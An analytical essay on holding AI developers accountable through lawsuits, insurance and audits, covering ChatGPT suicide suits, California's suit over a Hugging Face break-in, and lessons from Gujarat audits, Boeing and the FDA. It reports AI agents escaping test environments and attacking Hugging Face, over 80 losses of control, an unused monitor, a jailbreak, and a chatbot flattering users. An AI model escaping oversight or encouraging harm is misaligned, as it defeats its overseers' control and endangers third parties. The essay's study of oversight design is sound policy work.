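The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request involved deaths, including those of two minors. The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

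What the families must prove depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family can win by proving that a defective design caused the harm, even if the company was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove negligence.

Even if the courts call a chatbot a product, the usual tests for a defect may be hard to apply. A plaintiff often has to point to a safer design that the maker could have used, but the National Law Review notes that nobody can trace a given answer to a specific piece of programming. The families have a fairly good reply, because they object to features such as a memory that stores intimate details, flattery and human-like mannerisms, which OpenAI can change without knowing why the model produced a given sentence. They still have to show that these features contributed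 to each death, which is difficult because suicide rarely has a single cause.

Suits by third parties face a further obstacle. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this argument broadly, lawsuits will pose little risk to developers when a user harms somebody else.

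State governments can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over what a company told the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A false safety claim can break consumer law even if nobody can prove what caused a particular death. Florida's ten counts also include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

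### What changed after the suits

Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Setzer's mother sued. It must have prepared at least some of them earlier, perhaps because it knew about the death or expected a suit. A year later, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took full effect on November 25, 2025.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. About a month later, it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when a teenager showed signs of acute distress.

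| Change | Time since the harm | Time since the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces protections for minors | 237 days | Same day |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | 636 days | 399 days |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | 171 days | 34 days |
| OpenAI reports new safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in | 46 days | 82 days before California sued |

The timing suggests that the Raines' suit hastened the parental controls. But that may have been due to the publicity rather than the threat of liability, and the family could have gone to the press without suing. The evidence that liability led to Character.AI's ban is weaker, because by then the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and US senators had proposed banning them for minors.

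The new parental controls do little for children whose parents see no reason to turn them on. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI introduced the controls. His father, who is also suing, said the family had not been worried about ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families are still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

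### California's suit over the break-in

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. A public-interest nonprofit had already sued, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Hugging Face found that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. Victims with such limited losses may not find a suit worth its cost, but a state can still sue. This partly solves the problem Shavell described, in which harms are too small for any victim to pursue.

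One of the two laws the state relies on is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it does not have to find a customer who lost money by believing them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. OpenAI says it did not run its reasoning monitor on the tests that led to the attack. This is probably the state's stronger claim, though much depends on exactly what OpenAI promised and about which tests.

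The other claim is public nuisance, which requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right a community shares, such as safe use of a road. The state must explain how a break-in at one company harmed the public. It points to similar attacks on other organizations, including foreign government databases that held health information, and argues that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next.

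California courts have been fairly open to new uses of nuisance law. In January 2026 an appeals court declined to intervene early in a nuisance case against PepsiCo over the sale of a lawful, common product, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo Inc*. The order lets the case continue but does not decide whether the claim is valid. The Chamber had filed a brief opposing the claim.

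California argues in its complaint that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. This reply does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people, though it may be a good argument for a general rule.

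The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000, which would hardly affect how OpenAI runs its tests. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, they would owe $5bn. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

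The suit cannot have caused the safeguards OpenAI reported in August, which included more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The company may have expected a suit, but Hugging Face's disclosure and the damage to its own systems also gave it strong reasons to act.

The investigation has already shown that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide those details. A court could eventually force OpenAI to hand over internal records that neither customers nor most outside assessors can demand.

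Bonta also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works. Such an order could require monitoring of every risky test and would bind OpenAI whatever its own policy said. But a judge writing it would need to know which precautions work and what they cost, just as a regulator would. In Shavell's analysis, the main advantage of liability is that a court needs to know only the size of the harm, but this applies to damages and not to orders like this.

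### When insurance makes firms more careful

A company that might lose a large lawsuit may buy insurance. Insurance can make the company less careful because the insurer will pay for an accident, an effect economists call moral hazard. But the insurer also has reasons to inspect the company, refuse cover for reckless conduct and charge less for safer practices. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" hope this pressure will outweigh the moral hazard.

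Trout offers a way to predict when insurance will make a firm more careful. The first step is to identify why the firm would take too little care without insurance. It may be judgment-proof, for instance, or expect a government rescue, or have overconfident founders. The further its care falls short, the more an insurer could improve it. If the firm already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make it less careful.

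Whether the insurer fulfills that potential depends on the policyholder, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. An insurer can price car insurance sensibly because it sees thousands of accidents a year. It knows much less about the risk that an AI agent could shut down a power grid, and a rival that underestimates that risk can win the customer with a lower premium.

In the earlier worked example, a $300m precaution halved the 1% yearly chance of a disaster and so cut the fair premium for full cover by $500m. The insurer doesn't have to measure the reduction in risk perfectly, because the firm would save money by taking the precaution even if the insurer passed on only a little more than 60% of the $500m. But if the policy covered only a small part of the harm, the discount would be less than the cost of the precaution.

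Trout concludes that insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, since the market protects them least. For frontier AI, Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would ideally be a single specialized mutual, owned by its policyholders. The law would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one firm they cover. Trout thinks a requirement that also covered routine risks would be worse, and doubts that a suitable insurer would emerge without government action.

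A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut it and could learn from every developer's near misses. If it were a mutual, owned by the developers it insures, each member would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to insist on good safety practices across the industry. But if the members control the insurer, they may prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, a problem similar to regulatory capture.

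Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could benefit from greater demand for AI insurance. AIUC did not fund the research, according to the paper, and a monopoly mutual might even take business from AIUC. Trout also acknowledges that the paper does not compare insurance in depth with licensing or direct supervision, so its argument better supports adding insurance to other rules than replacing them with it.

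Legal experts Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold point out that insurance does little without liability. If courts decided that OpenAI has no duty to people whom a ChatGPT user attacks, an insurer covering OpenAI would expect to pay almost nothing for such attacks and would have no reason to ask how the company tries to prevent them.

### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking gives some reason for pessimism about insurance for AI. Cyber insurers have often judged a company's security from questionnaires, and have struggled to learn which precautions prevent losses. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on this market in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* to warn against relying on liability and insurance for AI.

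Lawsuits add to this difficulty. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, describes how lawyers usually direct the investigation after a breach. They often tell investigators not to write a full report, in case the other side obtains it and uses it in court. As a result, the insurer may pay for a breach without learning what went wrong. Similarly, an AI developer that fears a suit like California's may prefer to have its engineers explain an escape to its lawyers and put as little as possible in writing.

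Cyber insurers became stricter after they lost money. The rating agency Fitch found that in 2020, during a surge in ransomware, American insurers' losses on stand-alone cyber policies rose to 73% of premiums, from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Insurers then raised prices, and many refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. Extra login checks are a proven precaution, so some of this pressure probably improved security.

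This suggests that insurers can enforce good practice once they have learned from frequent losses what it is. Coding agents that delete customers' files may soon cause enough losses for that. Catastrophes will be too rare, so Trout's proposal is hardest to carry out for the risks it is meant to address.

### What insurers sell now

Many insurers have declined to cover AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude harm connected with generative AI from general business liability policies by using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy language for much of the American insurance industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services.

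Insurance exclusions for AI remove moral hazard, since a company without cover pays for its own mistakes. They also remove the insurer's reason to inspect how the company uses AI, and victims may get nothing if the company cannot pay. For a hospital with ample assets, the stronger incentive to avoid mistakes may outweigh these drawbacks. If a small firm's AI agent could do more damage than the firm is worth, the loss of cover mainly hurts the people the agent injures.

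Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. AIUC, Trout's employer, has advertised up to $50m of cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard covers areas such as security, reliability and harmful outputs, and certified companies must repeat technical tests every quarter. This is better than New York's hiring audits in one respect, because an insurer that pays for failures loses money if the audit is too easy. But AIUC also wants customers, which could push it to make the audit easier, and there seems to be no published evidence yet that certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

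Insurance cover for frontier developers is small compared with the worst harm they could do. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the amount was far lower. For the firm in the worked example, a $300m policy whose premium exactly reflected the risk would add only $1.5m a year to the financial benefit of a precaution that costs $300m. Insurance on this scale can help pay for ordinary lawsuits and make customers more willing to buy, but it cannot give a developer much reason to prevent a catastrophe.

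### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence that compulsory cover can work comes from the oil industry. When an oil company abandons a well without sealing it, oil and salt water can leak into groundwater. A small company could once drill, take the profits and go bankrupt before anyone made it clean up. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring companies to post a bond or a similar guarantee. A company with ten wells or fewer needed $25,000 of cover, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000.

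*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately, most of them small companies with worse environmental records than average. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4%, while the largest 20% produced as much as before. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved markedly.

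The companies that had been able to escape their debts changed most, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. The reform also cost little, because most of the state's oil came from large companies that the rule hardly affected.

Bond sellers in Texas had advantages that AI insurers would lack. They could look at a company's past violations, everyone knew how to seal a well, and the sums were small enough for an ordinary financial firm to guarantee. A similar rule might work well for companies that run delivery robots or sell simple AI agents, whose accidents are fairly common and limited in size. But it might drive out some careful startups along with the reckless ones if insurers cannot tell them apart.

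### Reactors and the nuclear pool

Nuclear power is a closer match for catastrophic AI risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American reactor operator must have cover for harm to the public, and the industry shares the cost of a large accident. Since 2024, each site has needed $500m of insurance from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute up to about $166m for each large reactor they run, spread over several years. With 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16.3bn. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any damage above it.

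Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others run their plants safely. The insurance pool paid out about $71m for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade plants. A mutual insurer that covers damage to the operators' own plants considers these grades when it sets premiums. Trout wants a similar arrangement for frontier AI.

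The size of the nuclear pool would be harder to match. Five frontier developers would each have to pledge about $3.3bn, and the total would still cover only 16% of a $100bn accident. All five might also make the same mistake, since they train similar models in similar ways.

Nuclear insurers have also always worked alongside federal regulators. An operator needs a federal license before it can run a reactor, and proof of insurance is one of the conditions. Federal inspectors work at each plant, and the government can order a reactor to shut down even if its insurer is satisfied. We therefore cannot know how safe the industry would have been with insurance but no licensing. The insurers could price their policies partly because the government had already set minimum standards for design, staffing and reporting. An insurer of frontier AI would lack most of these standards today.

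## When formal review changes outcomes and when it only adds cost

As with nuclear power, most AI cases have no comparison group that went without review. The table compares ten AI cases. Its last column is a judgment about what would probably have happened without the arrangement, and some entries are little better than guesses.

| Case | Power to stop | Pass mark tied to harm | Source of evidence | Observed correction | Cost or delay | Probable outcome otherwise |
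|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance of AI devices | Yes | Partly: comparison with an older device | Maker's tests, which the FDA checks | Better test evidence; effect on software unknown | 95 days for one product | Some products on sale after deficient tests |
| California robotaxi permits | Yes | Partly: "no unreasonable risk" | Company data and incidents on public roads | Cruise's cars off the road, Waymo's off freeways | 42 to 241 days for fare permits | Perhaps similar pauses, but shorter |
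| New York hiring audits | Only until an audit exists | No | Auditors whom employers or vendors pay | One employer avoids the tools for New York jobs | Audit fees | Much the same hiring |
| US directive on Fable 5 | Yes, under export law | No | A jailbreak that Amazon found | New classifier | About 18 days offline | A later or narrower patch |
| Chinese chatbot registration | Yes | Partly: 31 content risks | Company's own test, which officials check | One company adjusted its model | Months for that company | Looser political filtering; otherwise unknown |
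| EU general-purpose AI rules | After release | No | Mostly company documents | None with a public link to the inquiries | Not yet measured | Unknown |
| Companies' release rules | The company's own | Partly: thresholds the company sets | Company's own tests | Anthropic delayed training; OpenAI added monitoring | Six weeks at Anthropic | At OpenAI, probably the same changes after the break-in |
| Reactions to GPT-4o and Grok | No, except Apple's over its store | No | Users' and victims' experience | OpenAI withdrew an update; X and xAI partly restricted Grok | Little | A slower withdrawal; fewer limits on Grok |
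| Contracts and outside assessors | Buyers can cancel; assessors cannot stop a release | Rarely | Whatever the company agrees to show | Tighter surveillance terms in OpenAI's Pentagon deal | Legal and staff time | Weaker terms |
| Lawsuits | Only by court order | No | Company records that a court can demand | Parental controls in ChatGPT | Years without a verdict | Perhaps the same controls, later |

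The quickest changes to a product or its use were the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, Waymo's removal from freeways and the new classifier for Fable 5. In all three cases, somebody outside the company had seen the problem firsthand, so the company couldn't choose which evidence to show. In New York and the EU, reviewers depend mostly on what companies give them, and nobody has yet documented a change in the software. A power to stop the product doesn't explain this pattern very well.

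The power to stop matters more for what happens next. It let California, for instance, decide when Waymo's cars could return to the freeways.

Some cases don't fit this pattern. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model although nobody could have forced it to, probably because its customers disliked the flattery and an older version was ready. Anthropic delayed a training run though no accident or outside order had prompted it to. The FDA found deficiencies in evidence the makers themselves supplied, which suggests that a reviewer who has seen many similar applications can learn a lot from a company's own tests.

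The table is also biased toward corrections that leave a public record. If a developer fixes its software because it expects a tough review, there may be nothing to put in the fifth column. Other industries have much better data on this, including experiments that compare firms under different kinds of review.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its auditor, much as employers do under New York's hiring law. The rules look strict on paper, since an audit firm can check the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification for a false report.

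Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. At the price plants paid, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 plants. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditor and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings.

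Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors.

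In the earlier worked example, an 80% cut in misses would raise the share of missing precautions that a reviewer catches from 20% to 84%. At a cost of $150m a year, the gate would go from a loss of $110m to a gain of $18m.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes caused the results, because the treated plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For instance, higher pay without rechecks would leave a plant free to bribe its auditor. A law that required only random assignment might achieve much less.

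New York could copy most of Gujarat's audit scheme, because at least 11 organizations audit hiring tools and a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same data. But plants in Gujarat had a reason to reduce pollution, because the regulator could fine them, close them or have their electricity cut off. New York's law sets no such penalty when an honest audit finds that a hiring tool is biased.

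Frontier models are harder to recheck than chimney emissions. Two teams with the same instruments can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar readings, but there is no comparable instrument for whether a model would try to escape human control. Rechecks would therefore work better for plain facts, such as whether monitoring software was running. There are also few qualified assessors, and a developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to an assessor it had not chosen.

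### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

A reviewer with a full veto can still fail if the company does much of the reviewing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within two years, killing 346 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

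The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Business Jet Traveler reports that congressional investigators found several cases in which Boeing employees doing this work did not pass on information that could have improved safety. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the FAA never heard about them, and Boeing did not change the design enough. OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face attack were lost in a similar way.

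Better disclosure would not have been enough. The FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. This is closer to regulatory capture than the employees' silence, because the agency had the expertise and set it aside. The investigators' report, by the committee's Democratic majority staff, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

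The crashes don't show that market pressure would have worked better than the FAA's review. Boeing sold the plane to airlines, which are expert customers, and could expect lawsuits over every death. Those incentives also failed to prevent the crashes.

Regulators will have to delegate some of the checking of AI systems, and the EU already delegates more than the FAA did by letting companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. Boeing's case suggests that the people who do the checking should be required to report problems directly to the regulator, and protected when they do. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report problems but doesn't require them to report.

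### Deadlines for drug reviewers

Delay harms people waiting for a good product, and a deadline is the obvious remedy. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency promises to decide on nine out of ten applications by a fixed date. The limit was six months for drugs that promised a major improvement and 12 months, later ten, for the rest. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

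The deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines.

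It is much less certain that the rush made drugs riskier. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had a 14% chance of a severe safety problem later, against 3% for other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest on an American drug label. The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

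Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" warnings but said the FDA's own records also lacked many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If the FDA had really approved four of the 13 at some other time, the gap would shrink to about 11% against 7%. Such an error is plausible because the two sides disagreed on how common last-minute approvals were. The study put 88 of 314 drugs in that group, while an FDA official said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline.

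The 2012 study re-examined the question with 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the final discussions about labels and warnings get cut short. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out other obvious explanations. After they corrected for both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

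Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had its reputation to defend, and Carpenter had an earlier result to defend. The pile-up of approvals before deadlines is well established. Harm from it is plausible, but I would not base a law on the estimated size of that harm. Even if the harm is real, it would not make deadlines a mistake, since patients also gain from getting good drugs sooner.

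The White House framework gives the government up to 30 days with a frontier model. Officials don't have to rush an approval, but the developer may release the model after that even if testing is unfinished, just as if the tests had found no problems. The deadline could instead trigger a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, while testing continues. This would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

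### Inspectors and ethics boards

Some reviews impose a burden, and nobody knows whether they do any good. Research on human subjects in the United States usually needs approval from one of about 2,300 institutional review boards, committees that weigh the risks to participants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that the agencies that oversee the boards had never assessed how well they protect people (*Institutional Review Boards*, 2023). The agencies have since consulted experts on how to measure this but have not adopted a new method.

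*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. Most looked at procedures, and only seven studied the participants whom review boards exist to protect.

The delays from formal review are easier to measure than the protection it provides. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (Pearce, 2026) cites a project that cut a review board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, which suggests that much of the original wait was unnecessary. Pearce, a critic of the boards, also claims that more people die because of the delays than the boards protect. That could be true for trials of drugs for fatal diseases, but nobody can check it without a good estimate of how many people the boards protect, and no such estimate exists.

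Workplace safety inspections have a much better record, partly because researchers have tested them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign of lost jobs, lost sales or more firms closing.

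The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the evidence as moderate because the study was not quite a randomized trial. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors drew names, so they had to find comparison firms themselves.

The same researchers later studied a true lottery for inspections, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran among 13,251 dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that serious injuries fell by only 3% at the chosen workplaces, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.07). The figure probably understates the effect of inspections, because some of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected within three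 years.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even at the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries, the public cost was about $4,250 per injury avoided. That leaves out what employers spent on repairs, but it still looks like good value. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

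Workplaces stayed open during these inspections, so the results support checking products in use more than approving them before sale. New York could run a similar lottery among employers that use hiring software, and a year later compare how the tools of inspected and uninspected employers treat applicants. We would learn almost nothing from a lottery among frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and their worst accidents have not happened yet. The workplace studies needed thousands of sites to detect a change of a few percent in a common kind of injury.

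### Private referees

If officials know too little to review AI, they could license private organizations to do it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators and holds them to those outcomes, and AI developers must buy oversight from these regulators. Dean Ball has proposed a version called "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Suppose the government required that AI agents never reach computers outside their test environment. One licensed regulator might check the network settings while another tried to break out, and the government could compare how often each missed a flaw.

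*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes legislators' interest in this approach. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company defend itself in court. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have protected approved developers from some lawsuits.

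Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose the most lenient verifier, just as companies that issued securities before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around among credit-rating agencies for a good rating. Protection from lawsuits would make this problem worse, because a developer would have a reason to take only the precautions that earn approval.

GAO investigators invented a risky medical device and asked three private ethics boards to approve testing it on people. Two refused, and one member called it "the riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB, judged the device "probably very safe" and approved the trial. After the sting became public, Coast announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

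Two of the three boards did their job, but a company that can choose its reviewer needs to find only one lenient one. If each verifier independently had a one-in-three chance of being lenient, a developer choosing among five would have an 87% chance of finding at least one lenient verifier. The one-in-three rate is only illustrative, because three boards are far too few to estimate the real rate.

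The government can revoke a lenient verifier's license, as supporters point out, but only if it has officials who can recognize bad technical work, and a shortage of such officials is the reason for using private verifiers. The sting also gives reason to doubt this kind of oversight. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) reports that investigators also registered a fake review board with the health department, which then approved paperwork that relied on the board. An official admitted that the department did not consider whether such boards were adequate, although the law required it to.

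Another reply is the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for over a century and now takes its fees from manufacturers. Weil answers that fire insurers backed the laboratory in its early decades and would have paid for its mistakes. Today manufacturers want a mark that customers trust, because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might burn, but much of the harm from AI would fall on third parties.

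Weil therefore wants insurers to do the verifying. But Weil accepts that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor in the largest catastrophes, and wants public oversight to remain.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on insurers. Instead of choosing and paying their own private verifiers, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the verifiers and have a second verifier repeat part of the work. The public body would need less expertise than Weil fears, since engineering colleges, not the regulator, did the rechecks in Gujarat. Verifiers could still compete, but on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. The main weakness is that accuracy has to be measurable, which rules out many of the most serious AI risks for now.

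Politics may be a bigger obstacle to audit reform than design. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

### Conditions for a useful review

Formal review is most likely to be worth its cost under these conditions:

- The harm falls on people who cannot protect themselves by switching products. ChatGPT users could reject a flattering model, but leaving X would not have kept anyone out of Grok's images.
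- The company would not have fixed the fault anyway. Pony.ai corrected its code immediately after its crash, so losing its California permit probably added little safety.
- The reviewer sees evidence that the company did not select. Random assignment and rechecks made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, while the FAA missed warnings that stayed inside Boeing.
- The test measures the harm in question, and failing it has consequences. China's chatbot test has a pass mark but hardly covers hacking, and New York's bias audits have no pass mark at all.
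- The reviewer can stop the dangerous part of a product and leave the rest alone. California took Waymo off freeways only, whereas the directive on Fable 5 cost every customer the whole model.
- Running out of time does not turn an unfinished review into an approval. The disputed studies of FDA deadlines make this the least certain condition on the list.
- Somebody checks whether the review works. OSHA's lottery made that possible for workplace inspections, and after decades of ethics review there is still no comparable evidence for the boards.
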